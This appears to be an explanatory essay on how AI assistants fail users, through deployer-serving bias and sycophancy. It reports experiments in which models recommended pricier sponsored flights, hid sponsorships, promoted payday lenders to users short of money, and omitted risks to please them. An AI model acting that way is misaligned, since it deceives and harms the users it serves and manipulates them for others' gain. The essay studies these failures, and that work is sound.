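# Serving the Deployer or Pleasing the User: Two Sources of Assistant Behavior That Works Against the User

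## Users, deployers and the two ways an assistant can fail its user

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's questions in conversation and, increasingly, does tasks for them, such as comparing prices, filling in forms and buying tickets. Nearly all of today's assistants run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce text. An assistant's answers can be biased in two ways, though users tend to assume that it works for them. The company that runs the assistant has to earn money from it, which can bias answers toward whatever brings in revenue. The model was also trained partly on people's ratings of its answers, which can bias it toward whatever people like to hear. Researchers call this second tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or the user's own good would warrant.

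Suppose a traveler has to get from Boston to Denver on a Thursday. They tell a travel assistant that they have been eyeing a 6 a.m. flight, which costs $310 and has a 35-minute layover in Chicago, and ask which flight to book. The assistant has two other flights on its list. One leaves at 8 a.m., has a 90-minute layover in Chicago and costs $240. The other has almost the same schedule as the $240 flight but costs $430, and its airline pays the company behind the assistant a commission on every ticket.

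An answer that serves the traveler recommends the $240 flight and mentions that 35 minutes is a short connection at a big airport. An answer that serves the company recommends the $430 flight, calls it comfortable and well timed, and leaves out the cheaper fare. An answer that aims to please the traveler calls the 6 a.m. flight a great pick, with the whole afternoon free in Denver, and doesn't mention the short connection. Any of these would sound friendly and competent, and the traveler sees only one. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* raises the same worry that someone buying an airline ticket cannot easily know whether the assistant found the best deal or charged more and took a cut.

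In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation. Their simulated travel company earned extra on certain airlines' tickets and asked the model, in its standing instructions, to give those airlines priority. The request was worded as a suggestion, so the model could still recommend a cheaper flight on another airline, but most of the models they tested recommended the more expensive one more than half the time.

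### The parties and their instructions

The traveler is the *user*, the person the assistant is talking to or acting for. The travel company is the *deployer*, which runs the assistant and earns money from it. The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying model. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) makes the same distinction between training a model and deploying it to users. One company is often both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, while a travel site that rents a model from OpenAI is only a deployer.

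Sources use different terms for the deployer, the customer who builds a product on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models' behavior, calls this customer the "developer". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, uses "operator".

A deployer gives the model standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which the user usually does not see. OpenAI concedes that users may not know these instructions exist and may have different goals from the business that wrote them.

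An assistant does not fail its user merely by following the deployer, since many system prompt instructions are ordinary business decisions. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't rely on it for information about delays. In OpenAI's example, the deployer tells a math tutor not to give a ninth-grader the solution. The student asks for the full working and gets a hint, which displeases them but serves their interests. Anthropic lets operators limit or adjust what the assistant does for users but forbids them to turn it against users' basic interests.

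The *user's interest* is what would be good for the user, judged with full information and after reflection. *User approval* is the user's immediate favorable reaction, such as a good rating, a thank-you or a return visit the next day. The two differ in the pupil's case and in the traveler's, where praising the 6 a.m. flight would probably earn the best rating on the day and the worst one after a missed connection.

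### How training shapes the answers

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to answer them. The developer collects example requests with good answers, often written or chosen by people, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each word of those answers more likely. The model then applies the pattern to requests outside the set. Its behavior therefore depends on who chose the examples. If every answer in a set of travel conversations recommended a partner airline, the model would learn to recommend partner airlines, and it could do so even when the system prompt didn't mention airlines.

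*Preference training* uses judgments about answers to train an assistant. Typically, people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model on those marks to predict how a person would rate an answer, then adjusts the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. This process can produce flattery even if nobody wants flattery. If the raters slightly favor answers that agree with them, the second model learns that preference, and training pushes the assistant toward agreement through many small adjustments. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing models for human well-being, labels that reward affirmation teach a model to conflate emotional support with endorsement. A deployer can also influence this stage if it has a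 say in what counts as a good score.

### Pleasing the user and paying the deployer

Whether an answer pleases the user is a separate question from whether it profits the deployer, so an answer that is bad for the traveler can fall in any cell of the table below.

| | Profits the deployer | Does not profit the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleases the user** | Praises the traveler's overpriced favorite, which happens to be on a partner airline | Praises the 35-minute connection, on an airline that pays no commission |
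| **Does not please the user** | Interrupts the purchase of the $240 ticket to push the partner's $430 one | Misreads the date and books Friday |

Interrupting the purchase, a scenario that Wu and colleagues also tested, is a *deployer-serving distortion*, a departure from the user's interest that benefits the deployer or its paying partners. Praising the tight connection is an *approval-seeking distortion*, a departure from the user's interest that makes the user like the answer more. Praising an overpriced flight that the traveler favors on a partner airline has both effects, and nobody could tell from that answer alone whether the commission or the traveler's evident hope produced it. The Friday booking benefits no one. Much bad advice is likewise plain error, so anyone looking for a distortion has to rule error out.

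In these rows, "does not please" means only that the departure from the user's interest wins no extra approval. A traveler who never hears of the $240 flight may still be content with the $430 one.

### Two sources of engagement-driven answers

The table sorts answers by their effects, but the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) sorts them by cause in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. In arguing that developers owe users the kind of duties a trustee owes a beneficiary, he considers answers aimed at increasing engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. He claims that such answers have at least two sources.

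One source of assistant behavior that works against the user is the training method. Human raters reward affirmation, and RLHF trains the model to produce it, so even a charity that trained a model this way could end up with one that flatters users. The other source is the business model, along with any other incentive that does not center on the user. A company whose revenue depends on attention and retention has a further reason to train and configure the assistant for engagement, and even to move users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users cannot easily see either effect within a single exchange, because each reply can look helpful on its own.

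Lange ran no experiment here, and he overstates one step when he writes that sycophancy arises wherever developers use RLHF. RLHF trains a model toward whatever the raters reward, so raters who marked down unearned agreement would discourage it. The conditional claim in *Position*, that the trouble comes when labels reward affirmation, is easier to defend. The commission on the $430 ticket also falls outside Lange's claim as he words it, because the airline pays whether or not the traveler comes back, but it still involves a conflict of interest.

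His two sources do not correspond to the table's rows and columns either. A company that depends on return visits has a commercial reason to want the flattery that the ratings already produce, so a sycophantic answer may come from either source or both.

Lange builds on an account of alignment (the fit between an AI system's behavior and the goals it ought to serve) that has four parties, where most accounts have two. Gabriel and Keeling, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), name them as the assistant, the user, the developer and society. On their view, a system is misaligned when it disproportionately favors one of these at another's expense. One case they list is a developer gaining at users' expense, for example when the system manipulates a user to serve the developer's goals. They list this separately from cases where the assistant pursues some goal of its own against the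 user, where a user harms others with the assistant's help, and where society restricts the user too far for a collective end. They also include harms that favor nobody, such as when a system breaks and hurts its user, and the Friday booking belongs in this group.

The word "disproportionately" is important in this account because a company can profit without harming the user. If the airline with the $240 flight also paid a commission, the company would profit from giving the right advice and the traveler would have no complaint. Gabriel and Keeling admit that proportion still needs to be defined, and suggest that the principles for defining it should come from a fair process of public deliberation.

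Flattery is harder to place on Gabriel and Keeling's list than steering, which moves a user toward the choice the deployer prefers. Flattery doesn't favor the user, because it leaves them worse off. If the praise keeps a subscriber paying, it favors the developer at the user's expense. If it is only a by-product of training on ratings and earns nobody anything, it looks more like a harm that favors no one. Gabriel and Keeling think it quite possible that, given existing commercial incentives, assistants will overoptimize for what users prefer and become successful products that fall far short of what would be good for users.

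### What counts as the user's interest

All of this depends on what "the user's interest" means, and people disagree about that. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things a system might align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests and their values. The traveler's case shows how these can differ. The traveler instructed the assistant to name a flight, and their intention is to be in Denver on Thursday. Their past bookings might reveal a preference for early departures, and if they have promised themselves to spend less this year, that is also relevant to the answer.

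Revealed preferences are the easiest of these to collect but a poor guide on their own, because people can click on things that do them no good and that they do not value. Interests raise a different problem. Gabriel and Keeling object that a widely used framework, which asks assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, leaves the notion of interest undefined, as though a person's interests could always be added together without conflict. On many accounts of well-being, a good life has several ingredients, such as health and happiness, and these can conflict within one person.

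A workable standard is the answer the user would endorse with full information and time to reflect. Anthropic applies a similar standard to dependence on Claude, accepting reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then loses nothing by relying on the assistant. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Checking that promise requires a standard of this kind to define "non-beneficial".

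The standard is easy to apply to the flights. A fully informed user would know about the $240 fare and the commission, and hardly anyone who knew both would pay $190 more for a flight of the same length. Wu and colleagues chose their flights to make price the main point of tension. Most real choices are less clear, so someone has to guess what the informed user would say. A deployer making that guess can always suppose that the user, on reflection, would have preferred the partner airline. An assistant that is too quick to assume the opposite ends up scolding the user.

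### A user who wants comfort

Suppose the traveler booked the 6 a.m. flight after all, missed the connection, and so missed an old friend's funeral. That night they write that they know it was unwise to risk the connection, do not want tips about layovers, and would like some kindness.

The traveler already has the advice they are turning down, so full information adds almost nothing here. They would endorse a comforting answer, and a lecture would be both less welcome and worse for them. Anthropic takes much the same position on similar cases. A user who just wants to vent can turn off suggestions of professional help if there are no signs of risk, and a patient with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk it through without hearing how likely a treatment is to work.

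What the comfort says can still be wrong. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, separately measures soothing a person's feelings, helping them see the situation differently, and endorsing their existing view of events. Endorsement can be worded as warmly as soothing, so an observer can't distinguish them by tone. An assistant can soothe the traveler by saying that of course they are heartbroken, without falsely claiming that nothing they did made any difference. Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which a pet owner whose animal died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have acted differently. Claude should not necessarily claim that there was nothing they could have done, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity they lacked at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

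Some grieving travelers would rather hear a comforting lie. This makes it hard to judge an assistant by what a fully informed user would want, because people cannot take comfort in a statement they know is false. The test must instead ask what the informed traveler would choose for their grieving self, and a few people would choose to be deceived. Anthropic forbids Claude to tell even white lies, but it bases this rule on honesty and on the trust that a system talking with so many people has to keep. The rule therefore does not depend on showing that the truth is better for each person every time, which would probably be difficult.

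In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a qualitative study, several users described ChatGPT's validation as valuable support in distress, and some credited it with saving their lives. The paper recommends sycophancy that adapts to context. But such accounts cannot show whether the agreement or the warmth helped, and an assistant can be warm without agreeing to anything untrue.

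An assistant also shouldn't assume that everyone wants what this traveler wants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a survey in which people seeking advice rated how important various kinds of support were to them, from someone close or from an AI system. Understanding and care mattered much more to them from the person than from the AI (a gap of 0.77 standard deviations), as did validation (0.64), but the survey found no significant difference for practical information. This is a reason for an assistant to be slow to offer comfort nobody asked for, but not to refuse it to someone who asks.

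The traveler's request counts for so much because they know what they are declining. *Position* describes reports of conversations in which users expressed fear or doubt about strange things they believed were happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming the belief when it could have offered a mundane explanation. Those users may have wanted comfort as badly as the traveler did, but they did not have the facts, and an answer that withheld them fails the standard even if the users were grateful for it.

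## Distortions that serve the deployer

An answer contains a deployer-serving distortion when the assistant could have given another answer that a fully informed user would prefer, but the answer it gave benefits the deployer or a paying partner more. Recommending the $430 flight to the traveler is an example.

The definition leaves open whether the commission caused the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence causally, as the difference between two probabilities:

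P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product the assistant recommends, u is the user's preferences, c is the conversation, π is a commercial intervention, such as an instruction to favor partner airlines, and ∅ is no intervention. The "do" means that someone sets the system up with and without the intervention, holding everything else equal, and compares the results. If an assistant recommends the $430 flight in 60 of 100 conversations with the instruction and in 5 of 100 without it, the instruction's influence is 55 percentage points.

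This kind of influence is not always harmful. Qiu and Mei note that people with limited attention may benefit from a system that shows them relevant products. Their definition also covers influence by outsiders, such as a seller who rewords a product description so that models will pick it. This may harm the user, but the deployer earns nothing from it, so it is not a distortion that serves the deployer.

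### Where customization ends

A deployer can narrow what its assistant does without wronging anyone, as an airline does when it tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. The deployer distorts the answers when it makes the assistant worse at the job the user relies on it for. That job depends on what the user knows and can reasonably expect.

A customer on a shoe shop's website expects the shop's bot to sell that shop's shoes, and can look elsewhere for others. But if the customer asks which of the shop's shoes would suit flat feet, and the bot names the pair with the highest profit margin, the shop has distorted the advice. The same is true if the bot falsely says no other shop is cheaper. The bot may decline to compare prices if it tells the customer that it is declining. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that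 they can seek help elsewhere.

Sponsorship is harder to judge when it is disclosed, because disclosure lets users discount the advice but doesn't improve it. A travel site that lists a $430 flight as "sponsored" below a $240 one takes up only a few seconds of the traveler's time. But if an assistant discloses that the airline is a sponsor, recommends its $430 flight and never mentions the $240 one, the traveler still doesn't know about the cheaper fare that would change their mind.

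A hidden commission clearly distorts a travel site's advice when it varies by airline and changes which airline the site recommends. A site that earns the same amount from every airline has no reason to prefer one, though most travelers would probably still like to know about the commission.

A distortion can give the deployer influence rather than money. In July 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that, when asked for its opinion, the model had tried to align itself with the company by looking up what xAI or Musk had said, and xAI then changed the system prompt. If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to do this. A search like this badly serves a user who wants an independent assessment if it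 tilts the answer. The owner gains influence when a very large audience receives its opinions as an assistant's.

### How a deployer's interest reaches an answer

Training is the least visible source of these distortions, since it can tilt answers without any instruction. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from several companies to rank AI providers for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models from every provider ranked their own company's products higher than the benchmarks justified, by 0.2 positions on average, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. The finding does not show that any company intended this, since a model may have been trained on more of its maker's own material.

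The system prompt is the easiest route for a deployer, who can rewrite it in minutes. It is also the easiest for researchers to imitate, and most of the experimental evidence concerns it.

An assistant that searches before it answers tends to recommend what the search returns and ranks highly. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested this with a shopping agent, a model that browses a simulated store and buys on the user's behalf. When the store placed its preferred products in slots labeled as sponsored near the top of the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product in 63.3% of purchases, down from 100%. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 of 60 attempts to 48 of 60. The store gains from this distortion, but the agent's deployer gains only if it also runs the store or shares in the revenue.

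An ad can also appear in the text the model reads before it answers. Researchers have designed systems that auction off parts of the answer itself, down to single words. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented commercial product that sold such insertions as of May 2026.

Product metrics can produce a distortion that nobody planned. Suppose the travel company tries two system prompts, one asking for short answers and one for thorough answers, and neither mentions a partner airline. The short answers happen to leave out competing fares, so they sell more partner tickets, and the company keeps the short-answer prompt because of the higher sales.

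Qiu and Mei rank four forms of commercial influence from easiest to hardest to observe: naming a product, slanting the framing, redirecting what the user does next, and gradually changing what the user wants. They argue that companies and researchers have both concentrated on named products, the easiest form to govern, while the forms that matter most for users' autonomy remain poorly understood.

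### The flight-booking experiments

Wu and colleagues studied the system prompt in the most detail. They identified seven kinds of conflict between a user and a company, based on advertising regulation and linguists' norms for cooperative conversation, such as giving only as much information as the listener needs. Their experiments test whether a model will recommend a more expensive sponsored product, bring one up unasked, describe it too favorably, leave out its price or hide the sponsorship. They also test whether it will promote a paid service for work it can do itself, or a product likely to hurt the user. The figures below come from the first version of the paper, published in April 2026, which Wu and colleagues revised in August.

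In the main experiment, a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model is given two economy flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one that costs between $1,200 and $1,500 and another that costs between $500 and $699. The system prompt names three sponsoring airlines, picked at random to average out any bias a model has toward a particular airline. The prompt has three versions, with instructions to prioritize displaying the sponsors' flights, to try to guide customers toward buying them, or to favor them because company guidelines recommend it.

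The prompt also describes the customer, such as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker with an unpredictable schedule. The model reasons before answering in some trials and answers at once in others. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning condition.

Averaged over all conditions, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Poorer customers fared better with most models. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight to them more than half the time, though only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) did so less than 30% of the time. Reasoning widened the gap between wealthier and poorer customers. On average, it raised the sponsored rate by 17.5 percentage points for wealthier customers and lowered it by 9.0 for poorer ones,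 though the margin of error on the decrease includes zero.

Wealth may not fully explain the gap. The wealthier customers in these prompts were going to a concert, a vacation or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or help a relative in trouble. A model that spared the poorer customers may have been responding to their emergencies as much as to their incomes.

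Wu and colleagues also gave the customer a fixed amount of money. When it covered only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When it covered neither ticket, the rate was 31.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in the first case to models inferring that an unaffordable flight was unlikely to sell, so it may not reflect concern for the customer. Their statistical analysis of trials that varied wealth and commission suggested that most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the size of the commission.

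In a second experiment, the customer has already chosen the cheaper flight and asks to book it. The table shows the results for five models when they reasoned before answering, with the rate for poorer customers before the slash and the rate for wealthier customers after it. The last two columns count only the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Raised the sponsored flight | Described it more favorably | Hid the sponsorship |
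|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% | 61% / 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The April text gives inconsistent figures for how often Claude 4.5 Opus raised the sponsored flight. The discussion gives 28% and 50%, while the results table gives 56% and 69%. By either set of figures, Claude interrupted the purchase less often than Grok did.

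Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant would describe the sponsored flight more favorably at most half the time, and less often given the price. Grok's rates were far above this limit. Claude never praised the sponsored flight over the customer's choice, but it never made clear that the airline was a sponsor. Grok made the sponsorship clear in most cases. A model can therefore do well on one measure of loyalty to the user and badly on another.

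No model stated a false fact about either flight. On average, models left out the price in 21% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, mostly because of older or weaker models, and hid the sponsorship in 65%. A customer could check every statement in an answer that hid the sponsorship and still not learn why the assistant had mentioned the flight.

The third experiment's system prompt asks the model to promote sponsors when it believes this is "necessary for the user's benefit". In one of the experiment's two parts, a student asks for help with a math problem and the sponsors are paid study services. All ten models solved the problem themselves, so none withheld help to create a sale. Grok 4.1 Fast still mentioned a sponsor in 47% of answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

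In the other part, the user is short of money, perhaps for rent or a brother's insulin, and the sponsors are payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of answers, while every other model did so in at least 60%, and some in 100%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. Both groups again promoted payday lenders in nearly every trial, 958 of 1,000 for the open models and 200 of 200 for OpenAI's. The payday figures come from a keyword search, which would also count an answer that warned against payday loans. Maier and colleagues estimated that error at below 2% after reading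 30 answers, too few to rule out a rate of several percent.

Maier and colleagues also found that small choices in the scoring can reverse a result. Wu and colleagues had used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an answer disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues first gave their judge the tested model's private reasoning along with its answer, the judge counted the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning as disclosure. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, although the original paper had led them to expect about 96%. They corrected this by showing the judge only what the customer would see.

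### Were the models only following instructions?

A reader commenting on Leff's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objected, "AI agents told to prioritize sponsored flights prioritize sponsored flights?" Developers train models to follow system prompts, and a booking site may reasonably want its partners shown first. On this view, the experiments tested whether the models followed instructions, and whoever wrote the prompt is to blame.

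The usual reply is that the prompt only made a suggestion. This is convincing when the prompt asked the model to prioritize *displaying* sponsored flights, because the model could list the sponsor first and still recommend the cheaper ticket. It is less convincing when the prompt asked the model to guide customers toward buying from sponsors, because the company then wanted the model to recommend the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in rates between the wordings, so the models seem to have treated a request about display much like a request about advice.

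The prompts alone did not determine the answers, since models given the same prompts behaved very differently. Models often concealed sponsorships, though none of the prompts asked them to. In the payday loan test, models were instructed to promote the lender only if doing so would benefit the user. Recommending a payday lender to a test user who had just gambled away their life savings is hard to describe as following that instruction, even if a model might believe that a loan helps someone who is a few hundred dollars short on rent.

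The objection is right that the experiments show only how models behave when a deployer asks for favoritism. They don't measure how many deployers ask, and the models tested are no longer their makers' latest. But the traveler pays $190 too much whether obedience or some other disposition produced the recommendation. The distinction matters more for deciding who should fix the problem. Deployers choose what to request, and developers choose how much a model will go along with, as the difference between Claude 4.5 Opus and the other models on payday loans suggests.

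### A drug ad before the question

An ad may change a model's recommendation even when no one asks the model to favor the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. The researchers gave 12 models 33 physician-written clinical cases, each with a fixed set of treatment choices. The models read the case alone in some runs and immediately after a real, clearly labeled drug ad in others.

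The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it, a 12.6 percentage point increase that Qiu and Mei call the ad's influence. The effect varied widely between cases, and in four of them the models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

If the researchers had told the models to favor the ad, this would be another version of the flight experiment. Shryock mentions no such instruction and describes the ad's presence as the only change. If that is right, a plausible explanation is that models treat any text that comes before a question as relevant to it, including text that an advertiser paid for.

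The study is stronger evidence of influence than of harm. Many of the shifts were between clinically appropriate treatments, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A patient steered from one suitable drug to another may lose nothing, or may pay more for the same benefit, but the study did not examine costs or health outcomes. In a subset of written answers checked for mentions of the ad, only 29.9% acknowledged it. A doctor reading one of the others would see sound advice and have no reason to suspect an ad had affected it.

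### Ads in today's assistants

The drug study applies directly to a commercial assistant only if the ad reaches the model that writes the answer. OpenAI says this does not happen in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and has a language model nominate candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that this system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the ad auctions. The ad system therefore uses information from the conversation, but the answer should not depend on which ad wins. This separation would prevent the effect seen in the drug study, though it would not by itself prevent slower effects, such as a company favoring, in training or product tests, answers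 that lead to more ad clicks.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for free users and subscribers to Go, an $8-a-month plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The more expensive plans have no ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said the test was starting in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults only, and promised that ads would not influence answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI also began testing ads that month that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

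Other companies have set different limits. The table relies mainly on Qiu and Mei's survey of official statements from May 2026. Its entry for the Gemini app relies on Google's statement in January, which Fortune reported.

| Assistant | Where ads appear | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Ads are labeled, separate and do not influence answers |
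| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, with a generated introduction | The whole conversation can trigger an ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Above, below and in some countries inside the summary | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
| Google's Gemini app | None announced | No current plans for ads |
| Claude | None | No ads, no advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placements |

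Copilot separates ads from its answers less clearly than ChatGPT does. Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026), from a maker of ad-blocking software, found that ChatGPT shows a plain box labeled as an ad, while Copilot first writes a sentence connecting the sponsored content to the user's prompt. The box below that sentence is labeled "sponsored," but the sentence leading into it is new text written for that one user.

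These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves, and outside audits have so far checked only parts of them. An audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues found a difference by income in who sees ads, but its sample was too small for firm conclusions about race, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that ads appeared most often when users asked for product recommendations, in 10 to 14% of sessions.

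In a September 2026 audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 shopping questions from real users to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Among answers that recommended a product, 79% of ChatGPT's stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. Of those answers, 73% of ChatGPT's called a product the best, compared with 43% of Gemini's and 48% of AI Overviews'. The audit did not test whether advertising changed the answers, and confident wording is not evidence that anyone paid for the recommendation.

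Such a test would be difficult to run from outside. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor would need to repeat each question many times, with and without a paying advertiser, to separate the advertiser's influence from chance. The auditor also could not save effort by querying the version of the model that OpenAI sells to software developers, because that version and the ChatGPT website had only 12% of their displayed source sites in common for identical questions sent moments apart. This gap is also a reason for caution about applying Wu and colleagues' rates to finished products, since they tested models with their own prompts.

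### Paying for free access

The main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annualized $1 billion by the end of August, and says ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. That averages about a dollar per user per year, although many of those users saw no ads. Free users who dislike ads can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages.

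Critics doubt that the ads will stay separate from the answers. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog, foresees companies profiting from manipulating users on advertisers' behalf. The profits could be considerable, since *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that persuasion by a model can strongly affect which products people choose. Wu and colleagues object that an assistant with ads may be substantially less useful than one without, which would reduce the value of free access. Because only the free and cheapest plans carry ads, this loss would fall mainly on the people whom free access is supposed to help.

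Companies have some reason for restraint, because users who catch an assistant giving bad advice may leave. That reason is weakest when the bad advice is hard to notice, as it was in the drug study. Advertisers can help fund free access without influencing the answers. If the airline with the $430 flight buys a labeled box under the answer, its payment helps fund the free version, and the traveler still reads about the $240 fare first.

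## Distortions that win the user's approval

Most approval-seeking distortions are sycophancy, as when an assistant praises a traveler's choice of a 6 a.m. flight and doesn't mention the 35-minute connection. But an assistant may also please the traveler without agreeing with them or praising them, for example by promising an exact arrival time when it should admit that nobody can know it.

The word "sycophancy" suggests more than researchers can usually show. In ancient Athens, a sycophant made false accusations for personal gain, and in ordinary English the word now suggests someone who flatters on purpose. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, recount this history and object that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers. This matters because an answer that agrees with a user who wanted an argument does not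 win the user's approval. In experiments published in 2026, researchers have since asked people how they perceive such answers.

### Kinds of sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and classifies the behaviors in them in two ways. Sycophancy can concern the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). It can also be open, as in outright agreement or praise, or subtle, as in framing, omission or tone. The table applies these categories to the traveler and gives the number of papers that covered each one, though some papers covered several.

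| | Open | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Position: facts** | Drops a correct warning about the layover when the traveler objects (44) | Discusses airport restaurants without correcting the traveler's belief that the layover lasts two hours (11) |
| **Position: opinions** | Agrees that early flights are best because the traveler thinks so (30) | Lists only the advantages of early flights (16) |
| **Person: abilities** | Calls the traveler a brilliant planner (12) | Skips the weak points of the itinerary, as if so able a traveler must have considered them (1) |
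| **Person: feelings** | Tells the traveler they are right to be furious at an airline that did nothing wrong (11) | Leaves out the risky connection because the traveler sounds excited (5) |

Researchers have concentrated on open agreement about facts, probably because it is the easiest distortion to count. They ask a question with a known answer, push back, and see how often the model gives in. They have paid much less attention to the omissions in the right-hand column, although a traveler is less likely to notice a missing warning than to notice being called brilliant.

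A model can resist one kind of sycophancy and still show another. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark where models' correct answers are challenged, but as the least sycophantic on one built on personal advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreement and praise are separate behaviors inside models too, so a developer who reduces one should not expect the other to go away.

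Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% of them considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed widely about what counts as sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtle behaviors toward the user as a person, such as softened feedback, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. Among behaviors that concerned the user's position, open and subtle ones received almost the same ratings.

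### Courtesy, tact and changing one's mind

The experts had reason to hesitate over softened feedback. As *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues, the same polite or empathic wording can be good communication in one conversation and sycophancy in another. We can better judge whether an answer is sycophantic by what the user learns from it than by its wording.

Courtesy affects how the assistant addresses the traveler but doesn't change the advice. Tact affects the order and phrasing of bad news. A tactful assistant might start with the free afternoon in Denver and then say that a 35-minute connection is tight for an airport that size. The answer becomes sycophantic if the traveler can read all of it without realizing they might miss the connection.

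Changing one's mind is harder to separate from sycophancy, because a flattering assistant and a reasonable one may both end up agreeing with the user. Suppose the assistant has warned about the layover and the traveler replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Travelers sometimes know things an assistant doesn't, so the objection is a piece of evidence. *BASIL* (2025) raises this problem for studies that simply count changed answers. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an objection justifies:

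odds of being right after the objection = odds before × P(user objects | assistant is right) / P(user objects | assistant is wrong)

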